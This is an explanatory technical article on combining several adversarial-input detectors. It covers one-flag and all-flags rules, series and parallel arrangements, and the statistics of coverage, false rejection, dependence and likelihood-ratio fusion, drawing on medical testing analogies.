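# Combining several adversarial detectors: one-flag and all-flags rules, series and parallel arrangements

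## What the detectors, the fallback and the combining rules are

An adversarial detector inspects the inputs to a machine-learning system and flags any that look like attacks, meaning images, files or text that somebody has made or altered so that the system gives a wrong or harmful output. Engineers often put more than one detector in front of the same system, because a detector that does well against one kind of attack may do badly against another. They then have to decide what happens when the detectors disagree and, separately, whether every detector needs to see every input. Together, these decisions affect how many attacks get through and how many harmless inputs the system turns away.

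*ViTGuard* (2024) is a defence of this kind for image classifiers that are vision transformers (neural networks that process an image as a set of patches). It makes a reconstructed copy of each incoming image, and its two detectors use both the original and the copy. The defence treats the image as adversarial if either detector flags it, and as normal otherwise. *ViTGuard* combines the two detectors because their performance varies slightly with the attack and the classifier, so the pair suits a defender who does not know which attack is coming.

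Suppose the operator sends every rejected image to a person, who labels it by hand. If neither detector flags an ordinary photograph of a dog, the classifier's label stands. An altered photograph that only one detector flags goes to the person under *ViTGuard*'s rule. If the operator instead required both detectors to flag an image before rejecting it, the system would accept the altered photograph with whatever label the attacker wanted.

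### Scores, thresholds and two rates

For images there is a standard way to pin down what counts as an adversarial input. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021), an adversarial example $\hat{x}$ must lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of a genuine example $x$, so $d(x,\hat{x}) \leq \epsilon$. The limit is there for a reason: without it an attacker could simply replace the dog with a cat, and "cat" would be the right answer. (Attacks on language-model systems mostly have no such limit. A forged document need not resemble any particular genuine one.)

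The same paper builds the detector into the classifier by adding one output, $\bot$, which means "rejected". *Confusing and Detecting ML Adversarial Attacks with Injected Attractors* (2020) uses one function to answer yes or no to whether an input has been attacked, and another that tries to recover the prediction the classifier would have made before the attack. Separate detection functions are easier to combine, because each gives its own yes or no to count.

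A detector usually decides yes or no by comparing a score with a threshold. In *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* (2020), for example, a network reconstructs each input image, and one detector uses the distance between the image and its reconstruction as the score. Reconstructions of altered images are often blurry, which makes the distance larger than normal, so the detector flags an image when the distance exceeds the threshold. Another detector in the same paper classifies the reconstruction and flags the image if the two fall into different classes, so it needs no distance threshold.

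Where there is a score $s(x)$ and a threshold $t$, two rates describe the detector:

$$\text{TPR} = P(s(x) > t \mid x \text{ is adversarial}), \qquad \text{FPR} = P(s(x) > t \mid x \text{ is benign}).$$

The true-positive rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags. Suppose the detector receives 50 attack images and 1,000 benign ones, and flags 40 of the attack images and 20 of the benign ones. Its true-positive rate is 80% and its false-positive rate is 2%. A third of the 60 flagged images are benign. This fraction can't be calculated from the two rates alone, because it also depends on how common attacks are. Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so neither rate can fall.

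For a combination of detectors, the corresponding quantities are coverage, the share of attacks the combination catches, and the false-rejection rate, the share of benign inputs it rejects. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a benchmark of detectors that guard web-browsing AI agents against hidden instructions, also uses "coverage" for attacks caught, but some papers on classifiers that may decline to answer use it for the share of inputs answered. A system that rejected every input would have full coverage under the first definition and zero coverage under the second.

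### What happens to a rejected input

The fallback is whatever the system does with an input that the detectors reject. The simplest fallback is to refuse to classify the input, but whether that is acceptable depends on the application. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) notes that a cloud storage provider can decline to classify a picture, but an autonomous vehicle may not be able to, because the picture could be an important traffic sign.

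Other fallbacks try to produce an answer anyway. *Saliuitl* (Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) deals with adversarial patches, regions of an image that an attacker has painted over to mislead a vision system. It first checks for a patch attack and tries to recover the clean predictions only if it finds one. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes methods that change the prediction rather than the image, for instance by ruling out the class the attack produced and inferring the original one. It also suggests giving a less specific answer, so that if "car" and "truck" are both plausible, the system could report "vehicle". If a sensor has failed, a backup sensor can supply the missing data.

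A fallback can also substitute another input. The system in *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) retrieves written rules from a database for a language model to base a decision on. For each task, it retrieves ten ranked candidate rules but needs only three. When a detector flags a candidate, the system skips to the next one in the ranking. A false rejection does little harm in this design as long as enough candidates remain, but it does much more harm when every rejected image takes up somebody's time.

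*Adversarial Examples* (2017), another survey, describes MagNet, a defence in which the repair step is not a fallback. One or more detectors reject the obvious attacks, and a second network then reconstructs the images they cleared before those images reach the classifier. The reconstruction is meant to handle attacks too subtle for the detectors to flag.

### The recovery block

Software engineers had the recovery block, a structure that checks a result and tries something else if the check fails, long before anybody attacked image classifiers. Randell and Xu (2025), in *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations*, trace it to their 1975 paper and to work by a group at Newcastle. The abstract of *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (Randell, 1978), a reprint of that paper, gives the aim as coping with errors from leftover design flaws, not just occasional hardware malfunctions.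 Design flaws are harder to handle than a broken chip, which an identical spare can replace. A copy of a badly designed program has the same flaws, so the spare has to be a different program.

Melliar-Smith (1983), in *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques*, a report for NASA, sets out how the structure runs. A recovery block has a primary version of some piece of program, an acceptance test, and zero or more alternates that do the same job differently:

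1. The primary version runs.
2. The acceptance test checks the result. If the result passes, the program moves on and ignores the alternates.
3. If the result fails, or the primary version crashes or takes too long, the system restores the state it had just before the primary version started.
4. The next alternate runs from that clean state and faces the same test.
5. If the last alternate fails too, the whole block has failed, and any larger block around it restores its own earlier state and tries its own next alternate.

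Restoring the state wipes out all effects of the faulty version, so nobody has to diagnose what went wrong. The alternates are preferably simpler than the primary version and may well be slower. Old releases of the same program are a good source of alternates. An alternate may also produce a poorer result than the primary version, as long as the surrounding program can continue with it.

Melliar-Smith's example is a program that sorts a list of numbers, with three sorting methods to try in turn. The acceptance test requires the output to be in order and to have the same sum as the input. It does not check that the output contains the same numbers, because that would take more computation. A faulty method that turned 6, 1, 2 into 2, 3, 4 would therefore pass, since the output is in order and both lists add up to 9. The test checks that a result is acceptable, which is a weaker requirement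 than being correct, and the designer decides how much weaker to make it.

The test can therefore make two kinds of error, which correspond to the two error rates of a detector. It can reject a good result, which Melliar-Smith calls a spurious failure and which shows up in the error log. It can also accept a bad result, which is harder to find because nothing is logged. Operators of adversarial detectors likewise receive complaints about false rejections but may get no sign of a missed attack.

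How much does the test matter, compared with the alternates? Melliar-Smith works this out on the assumption that all the parts fail independently. In the simplest case, a block with no other blocks inside it, let each version give a wrong result with probability $f$, and let the test miss a wrong result with probability $g$. With one alternate behind the primary version, the probability that a wrong result slips out is

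$$gf + (1-g)f \cdot gf \approx gf.$$

With $f = 0.01$ and $g = 0.1$ that comes to 0.001009, against 0.01 for a program with no test and no alternate. A second alternate changes the figure only in the eighth decimal place. More alternates make the system less likely to run out of options, but only a better test reduces undetected wrong results. The model has no term for spurious rejections, a serious omission if it is applied to detectors, where benign inputs may far outnumber attacks. It also depends heavily on independence, as Melliar-Smith concedes, because recovery blocks do nothing against a design error that affects the test and every version.

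In this structure, the classifier is the primary version, the detectors' combined verdict is the acceptance test, and the fallback takes the place of the alternates. The algorithm in the supplement to *Saliuitl* (2025) is nearly the same. The classifier processes the image, and the detector computes a score from the classifier's internal features. If the score is below the threshold, the classifier's answer stands; otherwise, the recovery stage starts. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, by Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, includes recovery blocks among nine designs for classifiers that can reject their own output.

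The classical test examines results, so it tests each alternate's answer separately, but many adversarial detectors examine the input. If such a detector flags an image and the system passes the same image to a backup classifier, running the detector again will normally give the same flag, however good the backup's answer is. A system with input detectors therefore has to accept the alternate's answer without a retest, repair the input before testing again, or use a different test that examines the answer.

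### Rule and arrangement

The verdict that serves as the acceptance test may come from several detectors, and a rule turns their flags into one decision. Under the one-flag rule the system rejects an input if at least one detector flags it (logical OR). Under the all-flags rule it rejects an input only if every detector does (logical AND). With two detectors the rules differ only where the detectors disagree:

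| Detector A | Detector B | One-flag rule | All-flags rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| flags | flags | reject | reject |
| flags | clears | reject | accept |
| clears | flags | reject | accept |
| clears | clears | accept | accept |

The one-flag rule is a common choice. *ViTGuard*, the poisoned-database defence and *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* all use it, the last with three detectors. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) gives it as a formula. If each detector's score $D_j(x)$ is above zero exactly when it flags the input, then the combined score $D(x) = \max_j D_j(x)$ is above zero exactly when at least one detector flags the input. Replacing the maximum with the minimum gives the all-flags rule. *SafetyNet* (2017), a defence that rejects adversarial images, reports both rules for a pair of detectors. With three or more detectors, intermediate rules are also possible, and *WAInjectBench*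 tries a majority vote alongside the one-flag rule. In general, a rule sets a number $k$ and rejects the input when at least $k$ of the $n$ detectors flag it.

The arrangement determines which inputs each detector receives. In a parallel arrangement, every detector receives every input. In a series, the detectors run one after another, and each detector's verdict determines whether the input goes on to the next. A confirmation chain passes on only flagged inputs, so that the next detector can recheck them, while a screening chain passes on only cleared inputs, in case the previous detector missed an attack.

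Medicine has names for both the rules and the arrangements. In *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) describe testing for latent tuberculosis in which everybody gets a skin test and only those who test positive get a second test. They call this "serial testing", and they call giving all the tests to all the patients "parallel testing". The OR rule is called "believe the positive" and the AND rule "believe the negative". Two tests that every patient takes are therefore parallel tests, even if the doctor requires both to be positive before making a diagnosis.

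Both the all-flags rule and the one-flag rule can be run in series with the same verdicts as in parallel, provided each detector's answer depends only on the input. Under the all-flags rule, both detectors must flag an input to reject it, so a confirmation chain can skip the second detector when the first clears the input. This is why "serial" is easily confused with the all-flags rule. Under the one-flag rule, a single flag is enough to reject, so a screening chain can skip the second detector when the first flags the input.

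A chain can save computation. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) gives the formula for a screening chain, although its detectors test for signs that a language model is unsure of its answer, not for attacks. If detector $i$ uses $c_i$ units of computation per input and passes on a share $\beta_i$ of the inputs it receives, then two detectors use an average of $c_1 + \beta_1 c_2$ per input in a chain and $c_1 + c_2$ in parallel. The chain never uses more on average, so it makes sense to put a detector that uses little computation first.

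A confirmation chain cannot implement the one-flag rule, because an attack that the first detector clears never reaches the second (this is starvation). Chains also leave no record of the second detector's output on inputs that stop at the first. Fanshawe and colleagues warn that accuracy estimates from studies with serial testing are generally biased unless the analysis allows for the patients who never took the later test. An engineer who wants to know how a pair of detectors behaves is better off running both on every test input, even if the finished system will use a chain.

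### "Blacklist" and "whitelist"

Some engineers would call these blacklist and whitelist rules. In computer security, a blacklist blocks what is on it and admits everything else, while a whitelist admits only what is on it. For detectors, a blacklist rule rejects whatever a detector flags, and a whitelist rule accepts whatever a detector clears.

With a single yes-or-no detector, "accept what is cleared" and "reject what is flagged" are the same rule, since every input is either flagged or cleared. With two detectors, "accept what is cleared" is ambiguous. If it means cleared by at least one detector, an input is rejected only when both flag it, which is the all-flags rule. If it means cleared by both, a single flag is enough to reject, which is the one-flag rule and what "blacklist" was supposed to mean. "Reject what is flagged" is ambiguous in the same way.

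Under one workable convention, one detector's verdict can be enough to decide the outcome. A blacklist rule rejects an input if any detector flags it (the one-flag rule), and a whitelist rule accepts an input if any detector clears it (the all-flags rule). The convention is consistent but counterintuitive to anyone from computer security, where a whitelist is normally the stricter policy. Here it is the more lenient one, because an attack needs to fool only one detector. *ViTGuard*, *WAInjectBench* and *SafetyNet* all state their rules unambiguously, as the number of detectors that must flag an input.

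## How each rule changes attacks caught and benign inputs rejected

The one-flag rule rejects an input if any detector flags it, while the all-flags rule rejects it only if every detector does. Adding a detector can therefore only raise the rates of attacks caught and benign inputs rejected under the one-flag rule, and only lower them under the all-flags rule. How much the two rates change depends on how good each detector is and how often the detectors make the same mistakes.

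### The formulas for independent detectors

The arithmetic is simplest when the detectors make their mistakes independently. Among attacks, a flag from one detector then tells you nothing about whether another will flag the same input, and likewise among benign inputs. (Over all inputs together the flags will still tend to coincide, because any useful detector flags attacks more often than benign inputs.)

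Let detector $i$ flag a share $t_i$ of attacks and a share $f_i$ of benign inputs. It misses an attack with probability $1-t_i$, so all $n$ detectors miss it with probability $\prod(1-t_i)$, and the one-flag rule catches the rest. The all-flags rule catches an attack only when all $n$ detectors flag it, which has probability $\prod t_i$. Putting $f_i$ in place of $t_i$ gives the false-rejection rates:

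$$\text{one flag:}\quad 1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-t_i) \ \text{ of attacks}, \qquad 1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-f_i) \ \text{ of benign inputs};$$

$$\text{all flags:}\quad \prod_{i=1}^{n}t_i \ \text{ of attacks}, \qquad \prod_{i=1}^{n}f_i \ \text{ of benign inputs}.$$

In an invented example, detector A catches 90% of attacks and wrongly rejects 5% of benign inputs, while detector B catches 80% and wrongly rejects 2%. If their errors are independent, the one-flag rule catches $1 - 0.10 \times 0.20 = 0.98$ of attacks and rejects $1 - 0.95 \times 0.98 = 0.069$ of benign inputs. The all-flags rule catches $0.90 \times 0.80 = 0.72$ of attacks and rejects $0.05 \times 0.02 = 0.001$ of benign inputs. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are attacks, the one-flag rule catches 98 of them and rejects about 683 benign inputs, and the all-flags rule catches 72 and rejects about 10.

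| | Attacks caught (of 100) | Benign inputs rejected (of 9,900) | Share of rejections that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| B alone | 80 | 198 | 29% |
| One-flag rule | 98 | about 683 | 13% |
| All-flags rule | 72 | about 10 | 88% |

Compared with running A alone, adding B under the one-flag rule catches 8 more attacks and rejects 188 more benign inputs. Adding B under the all-flags rule catches 18 fewer attacks and rejects 485 fewer benign inputs.

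Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025) derive the same formulas for medical tests in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*. Their "sensitivity" is coverage, and their "specificity" is one minus the false-rejection rate. The effects of both rules grow with the number of detectors. If ten independent detectors each catch 90% of attacks and reject 2% of benign inputs, the one-flag rule would reject 18% of benign inputs, and the all-flags rule would catch only 35% of attacks.

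### Requiring at least k flags

The rules in between, which require at least $k$ flags from $n$ detectors, need a longer formula. To get the coverage, add up the probabilities of every set of flags that is large enough:

$$\sum_{|S|\ge k}\ \prod_{i\in S}t_i\prod_{i\notin S}(1-t_i),$$

where $S$ is the set of detectors that flag the attack. Setting $k=1$ gives the one-flag rule and $k=n$ the all-flags rule. For two flags out of three the sum simplifies to $t_1t_2+t_1t_3+t_2t_3-2t_1t_2t_3$, and the false-rejection rate is the same expression in $f$.

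Suppose the operator adds a detector C that catches only 70% of attacks but rejects just 1% of benign inputs. Requiring two flags out of three catches 90.2% of attacks and rejects 0.17% of benign inputs, or about 17 of the 9,900. Detector A alone catches slightly fewer attacks and rejects 495 benign inputs. Any two of the three detectors are enough to catch an attack, but two rarely flag the same benign input if the detectors are independent.

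This fits a result on radar-like sensors. In *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems*, Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias (1987) found that a combination of three or more sensors can do better than its most reliable sensor, even if each one reports only a yes or no. In medicine, Fanshawe and colleagues describe screening methods that set $n$ and $k$ to meet a target for each kind of error.

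Three independent detectors, each with coverage $t$, reach a coverage of $3t^2-2t^3$ by majority vote, which is higher than $t$ only if $t$ is above one half. If each detector catches 40% of a new kind of attack, for example, the majority vote catches only 35%.

### The base rate and precision

The last column of the table is precision, the share of rejected inputs that really are attacks. It depends on the base rate $\pi$, the share of all inputs that are attacks. A rule with coverage $T$ and false-rejection rate $F$ has

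$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi T}{\pi T+(1-\pi)F}.$$

The odds that a rejected input is an attack equal the odds for all inputs multiplied by $T/F$. This multiplier is about 14 for the one-flag rule and 720 for the all-flags rule. With one attack per 99 benign inputs, the one-flag odds are about 14 to 99, which gives the 13%.

If one input in 1,000 is an attack, precision is 1.4% under the one-flag rule and 42% under the all-flags rule. If half the inputs are attacks, as in a balanced test set, the figures are 93% and 99.9%. So if attacks are rare in use, precision measured on a balanced test set is a poor guide to how many of the flagged inputs will be false alarms.

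The share of positive results that are correct also falls sharply in real diagnostic tests when infection is rare. Elschner, Laroucau and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of the comparative accuracy of the complement fixation test*, studied blood tests for glanders, a bacterial disease of horses. The test that international trade rules prescribe caught 98.0% of infected animals and wrongly flagged 3.6% of healthy ones. They calculated that 45.4% of its positive results would be correct if 3% of animals were infected, but only 2.6% if 0.1% were.

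For two independent tests that each do better than chance, Böttcher and colleagues show that the all-flags rule has the higher precision at every base rate. The one-flag rule leaves a smaller share of attacks among accepted inputs. In the example, 2 of some 9,200 accepted inputs are attacks under the one-flag rule, against 28 of 9,900 under the all-flags rule. An operator with overloaded reviewers will care more about precision, and one who cannot tolerate a single successful attack will care more about how many attacks are accepted.

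### Detectors that miss the same attacks

Everything so far has assumed independence, and two detectors trained on similar data or looking at similar features are unlikely to be independent. An attack that is hard for one of them will often be hard for the other. A single number per class of input is enough to correct the formulas for two detectors. Among attacks, let $c$ be the covariance of the two flags, which is the probability that both detectors flag an attack minus what independence would predict:

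$$c=P(\text{both flag}\mid\text{attack})-t_1t_2.$$

The coverage of the all-flags rule is then $t_1t_2+c$. The one-flag rule has coverage $t_1+t_2-t_1t_2-c$, because adding the two detectors' catches counts the shared ones twice. If $c$ is positive, the one-flag rule loses exactly what the all-flags rule gains, and the two coverages always add up to $t_1+t_2$. For A and B:

| Covariance among attacks | Attacks both miss (of 100) | One-flag coverage | All-flags coverage |
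|---|---|---|---|
| −0.02 (lowest possible) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 0 (independent) | 2 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| 0.05 | 7 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| 0.08 (highest possible) | 10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

A covariance of 0.05 more than triples the number of attacks that get past both detectors. At 0.08, B catches no attacks that A misses, so under the one-flag rule it adds only false rejections.

The limits exist because both detectors can't flag more attacks than the weaker one flags, and can't flag fewer than the overlap that their rates force on them. A and B flag 90 and 80 attacks out of 100, so they must share at least 70. In general,

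$$\max(0,\,t_1+t_2-1)-t_1t_2\ \le\ c\ \le\ \min(t_1,t_2)-t_1t_2.$$

Some studies instead report a correlation, which is $c$ divided by $\sqrt{t_1(1-t_1)\,t_2(1-t_2)}$. For A and B the divisor is 0.12, so the highest possible correlation is 0.67. At that correlation none of B's benefit remains, although a reader could mistake 0.67 to mean that a third of it does.

Böttcher and colleagues give bounds, known as the Boole–Fréchet inequalities, that hold for any number of detectors and any dependence between them. The one-flag rule's coverage is at least that of the best single detector, and its false-rejection rate is at most the sum of the individual rates. For A and B, this guarantees at least 90% coverage and at most 7% false rejections, which are the strongest guarantees possible from the separate rates alone.

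Benign inputs have their own covariance, $d$, which need not be close to $c$. The false-rejection rate is $f_1f_2+d$ under the all-flags rule and $f_1+f_2-f_1f_2-d$ under the one-flag rule. For A and B, $d$ can lie anywhere from −0.001 to 0.019. If $d=0.01$, because some unusual but harmless inputs tend to set off both detectors, the one-flag rate falls from 6.9% under independence to 5.9%. The all-flags rate rises from 0.1% to 1.1%, an elevenfold increase, because the rate under independence was so low. If $c=0.05$ as well, the all-flags rule's precision falls from 88% to 41%.

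The all-flags rule can be worse than a single detector. Suppose A and B are independent on attacks, but A also flags every benign input that B flags ($d=0.019$). Requiring both flags then rejects 2% of benign inputs and catches 72% of attacks, while B alone rejects the same 2% and catches 80%.

Fanshawe and colleagues describe how dependence between detectors affects each rule. The one-flag rule works best when the detectors miss different attacks but raise false alarms on the same benign inputs. The all-flags rule works best when they catch the same attacks but raise false alarms on different benign inputs. A pair chosen for one rule may therefore work poorly under the other.

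### How much dependence real tests show

Medical researchers have often given several tests to the same patients, so their counts can be used to calculate the dependence between tests. The formulas also apply to adversarial detectors because they only involve yes-or-no answers. The sizes of the effects don't carry over because an attacker, unlike a virus, can study the detectors and redesign the attack to evade them.

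Elschner and colleagues ran their tests on 254 infected animals and 2,959 healthy ones. Two of the tests detect antibodies, IDVet using a partly purified extract of the bacterium and Hcp1 using a single laboratory-made protein. IDVet caught 92.5% of the infected animals and Hcp1 caught 95.3%. If the two were independent, the one-flag rule would catch 99.6%, missing about one animal. In the published counts, both tests missed the same six animals, so the rule caught 97.6%. Among the healthy animals, IDVet raised 14 false alarms and Hcp1 raised 13, and one animal set off both. If the tests were independent, the expected number of shared false alarms would be 0.06. One shared false alarm is far too few to estimate a rate from. This is a general problem with the all-flags rule, because a lower false-rejection rate takes more benign inputs to measure.

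Böttcher and colleagues studied all 36 pairs of nine rapid antibody tests for COVID-19. Among infected people, both tests in a pair were positive 1.42 times as often as independence predicts, on average. For two tests that each catch 60%, a factor of 1.42 would cut one-flag coverage from 84% to about 69%. It could not apply to A and B, whose factor can't exceed 1.11 because they already catch most attacks. Among uninfected people, both tests were negative 0.99 times as often as independence predicts, on average. This is weak evidence of independence because the tests typically cleared at least 95% of uninfected people, so the factor would be close to 1 even if the few false alarms coincided.

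Running the same test twice is an extreme case. Fanshawe and colleagues use data on a stool test for bowel cancer that patients took twice. The first result alone had a sensitivity of 0.900. If the two results were independent, adding the second under the one-flag rule would raise sensitivity to 0.990 and lower specificity to 0.811. Sensitivity actually stayed at 0.900, because the second test missed the same one cancer as the first, and specificity was 0.864. With only ten cancers in the data, the true sensitivity is very uncertain, but it would be unwise to rely on the predicted 0.990.

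Choosing tests that work on different principles doesn't guarantee independence, though it should help. In *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, Mathevon, Foucras and colleagues (2017) tested 1,197 sheep for paratuberculosis, a gut infection. Two of the tests were for antibodies in blood, and the third was for the bacterium's DNA in faeces. Nobody knew for certain which sheep were infected, so the researchers fitted statistical models with and without covariances between tests and compared them on a score for which lower is better. The best model scored 120. A model that treated the two antibody tests as independent scored 228, and one that treated the DNA test as independent of the antibody tests scored 134. The dependence between the DNA and antibody tests was clear only among uninfected sheep, where the all-flags rule is most vulnerable to it.

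If nobody has measured the dependence between the detectors, Fanshawe and colleagues suggest trying a range of plausible correlations. If A's and B's results on attacks have a correlation of 0.25, the one-flag rule catches 95% of attacks, and at 0.5 it catches 92%. Either figure is safer for planning than the 98% that assumes independence.

### Comparing rules at the same false-rejection rate

The one-flag rule caught 98 attacks in the example and the all-flags rule caught 72, but the one-flag rule also rejected nearly 70 times as many benign inputs. Most detectors can catch more attacks if the operator lowers the threshold and accepts more false rejections. A fair comparison therefore requires retuning the thresholds separately for each rule so that both have the same total false-rejection rate, then comparing how many attacks each one catches.

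To do this for A and B requires some assumption about their scores. Suppose each detector's scores follow a bell curve on benign inputs and the same curve, shifted upwards, on attacks, with shifts that reproduce the rates given above. Suppose also that the detectors are independent, and that under each rule the operator sets both to the same individual false-rejection rate. The coverages are then:

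| Total false-rejection rate | A alone | One-flag rule | All-flags rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90.0% | 97.1% | 96.9% |
| 0.1% | 43.5% | 58.0% | 72.9% |

When the combined system may reject 5% of benign inputs, the two rules catch nearly the same share of attacks. Under the one-flag rule, each detector may reject only about 2.5% of benign inputs. Under the all-flags rule, each can reject 22%, because few benign inputs set off both, and at that threshold each detector catches over 98% of attacks. When the limit is 0.1%, the all-flags rule catches considerably more attacks. Other score distributions, or dependent detectors, could change the ranking. But a paper that reports higher coverage for the one-flag rule without holding false rejections constant provides very little evidence about the rule.

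An engineer should therefore choose the thresholds and the rule together, rather than tuning each detector separately first. *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* (Viswanathan and Varshney, 1997) reviews the theory for doing this. For independent detectors, one can find the best thresholds for each sensible rule under the limit on false alarms, then keep the rule that detects most. A rule is sensible if an extra flag never turns a rejection into an acceptance. There are 168 such rules with four detectors and 7,581 with five, so the full search is practical only for a handful of detectors. When the detectors' observations are dependent, the problem is in general intractable.

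### Weighing the flags by likelihood ratio

If the thresholds are fixed, finding the best rule is much easier. There are only four possible patterns of flags from two detectors, and a rule is just a choice of which patterns to reject. The natural measure of a pattern is its likelihood ratio, the share of attacks that produce it divided by the share of benign inputs that do. For A and B, if they are independent:

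| Pattern | Share of attacks | Share of benign inputs | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 0.72 | 0.001 | 720 |
| Only B flags | 0.08 | 0.019 | 4.2 |
| Only A flags | 0.18 | 0.049 | 3.7 |
| Neither flags | 0.02 | 0.931 | 0.02 |

Rejecting a pattern of flags catches the share of attacks that produce it, but also rejects the share of benign inputs that produce it. For a given limit on the false-rejection rate, the best rule rejects the patterns with the highest ratio of the first share to the second, working down until it reaches the limit. Barreno, Cárdenas and Tygar (2007) prove in *Optimal ROC Curve for a Combination of Classifiers* that no other rule using the same flags catches more attacks within the same limit. The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, and does not require the detectors to be independent.

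Working down the table gives the all-flags rule, then "reject whatever B flags", then the one-flag rule. "Reject whatever A flags" never appears, although A has higher coverage, because B raises so few false alarms that a flag from B alone is slightly stronger evidence of an attack than one from A alone.

When the budget for rejected benign inputs falls between the rates of two rules, an operator can meet it by choosing at random which rule to apply to each input, as Scott, Niranjan and Prager show in *Realisable Classifiers*. With a budget of 5%, applying the one-flag rule to a random 61% of inputs and B alone to the rest catches 91.0% of attacks, against 90% for A alone at the same rejection rate. However, two identical inputs can get different verdicts, and an attacker who can resubmit an input can keep trying until it gets the more lenient rule.

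The best choice also depends on the base rate of attacks and on how bad each kind of mistake is. At a base rate of 1%, it is worth rejecting inputs with a given pattern of flags if a missed attack is worse than N false rejections, where N is 99 divided by the pattern's likelihood ratio. The all-flags rule is best if a missed attack is as bad as 10 false rejections, following B is better at 25, and the one-flag rule is best from about 27 upwards. If attacks are ten times rarer, the one-flag rule makes sense only when a missed attack is at least as bad as about 270 false rejections.

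With more detectors, one can calculate the ratio as a weighted vote. *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* (Chair and Varshney, 1986) derives this rule for independent detectors. Each flag adds $\ln(t_i/f_i)$ to a total, and each clearance adds the negative number $\ln\big((1-t_i)/(1-f_i)\big)$. The system rejects the input if the total is high enough. A flag from A adds 2.9 and a flag from B adds 3.7. A clearance from A subtracts 2.3, while one from B subtracts only 1.6 because B misses more attacks.

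For A and B the weighting hardly matters. Following B catches 80% of attacks at a false-rejection rate of 2%, while a random mixture of the two fixed counts would catch 79.3%. The gain is larger when detectors differ more in quality. Böttcher and colleagues combine three rapid COVID-19 tests with sensitivities of 74.8%, 68.1% and 68.7%. The last of these, made by Siemens, had a median false-positive rate of zero. Requiring any two positives out of three would catch 79.1% of infections, if the tests were independent. Accepting a positive from Siemens alone, or from both of the others, catches 84.6%. Both rules have a false-positive rate of 0.003%, so a fixed count throws away five and a half points of coverage by treating a Siemens positive like any other. (The zero is itself an estimate, and the true rate could be as high as 2%.)

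Dependence can change the ranking of the patterns. With $c=0.05$ among attacks and independence among benign inputs, the ratio for "only B flags" drops from 4.2 to 1.6, below the ratio for "only A flags", which drops to 2.7. With $c=0.08$, no attack sets off B alone, so an input that only B flags must be benign, but the one-flag rule still rejects it.

Barreno and colleagues prove that the one-flag and all-flags rules are always among the optimal rules for independent detectors that each beat chance. They also construct dependent detectors for which neither rule is optimal. In one example, the all-flags rule catches 32.5% of attacks and rejects 10% of benign inputs. Rejecting only the inputs that the first detector flags and the second clears catches more attacks, 37.5%, and rejects the same share of benign inputs. No weighted vote with positive weights can express this rule, because a flag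 from the second detector always raises the total. The example is artificial, and its second detector is barely better than chance, flagging 42.5% of attacks and 40% of benign inputs.

Ranking the patterns without assuming independence is hard in practice because it takes a lot of labelled data. An engineer has to run all the detectors on labelled inputs and count how often each pattern occurs, but ten detectors have 1,024 patterns, many of which will never appear in the sample. *Optimal data fusion of correlated local decisions in multiple sensor detection systems* (1992) extends Chair and Varshney's formula to dependent detectors, but the extended formula requires correlations of all orders. For ten detectors, that means 1,013 correlations for attacks and another 1,013 for benign inputs. Less exhaustive searches can still help. Khreich, Granger and colleagues (2010) report in *Boolean Combination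 of Classifiers in the ROC Space* that their method of building logical combinations did significantly better than plain AND and OR, especially with limited and imbalanced training data.

Even the simpler weighted vote needs every detector's $t_i$ and $f_i$. *Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* notes that these values are not always available and proposes estimating them during operation by checking each detector against the combined verdict of the others. This is risky when the detectors share a weakness. If two of three detectors miss a new kind of attack, the third's correct flags will look like false alarms and its vote will lose weight.

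## Why an upstream miss can keep an attack from later detectors

In the calculations so far, every detector received every input. In a chain, an early mistake can decide an input's outcome before the later detectors run. Take detectors A and B again, with 100 attacks and 9,900 benign inputs. A catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of benign inputs, while B catches 80% and wrongly flags 2%.

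### The confirmation chain and its ceiling

In a confirmation chain, B rechecks whatever A flags. A flags 90 of the 100 attacks and clears 10, and the system accepts those 10 without running B on them. If the detectors are independent, B flags 72 of the 90 attacks it receives. A perfect detector in B's place would flag all 90 but would not receive the other 10. Fanshawe and colleagues describe the same problem in medicine, where a first test with poor sensitivity keeps ill patients from getting a second test that might have detected their disease.

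Because a confirmation chain applies the all-flags rule, it can't catch more attacks than any one of its detectors would catch alone:

$$\text{coverage of the chain}\ \le\ \min(t_1,\dots,t_n).$$

A chain can catch no larger a share of attacks than its weakest detector does, regardless of the number of detectors, their order or any dependence between them. For A and B, the limit is 80%, which is B's coverage. If three detectors catch 99%, 99% and 60% of attacks, the chain catches at most 60%.

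Changing the order of the same detectors doesn't change any decision. If A goes first, 10 attacks get past A and another 18 get past B, compared with 20 past B and another 8 past A if B goes first. Both orders let 28 attacks through and reject about 10 benign inputs. The order does change how many inputs the second detector has to check, which is 585 if A goes first and 278 if B does. Putting A first takes less computation overall if running A on an input takes less than about 97% of the computation that running B takes.

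Pokharel, White and colleagues simulated this trade-off for COVID-19 in *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* (2022). They assumed that a rapid test catches 70% of infections and wrongly flags 3% of healthy people, while a laboratory test catches 90% and wrongly flags 2%. They also assumed that the two tests are independent. In a population of 100,000 with 20,000 infections, giving the laboratory test only to people with a positive rapid test finds 12,600 infections and misses 7,400. It produces 48 false positives, against 2,400 for the rapid test alone. The laboratory runs 16,400 tests instead of 100,000, and the average wait for a result falls from 24 hours to 4.4 hours.

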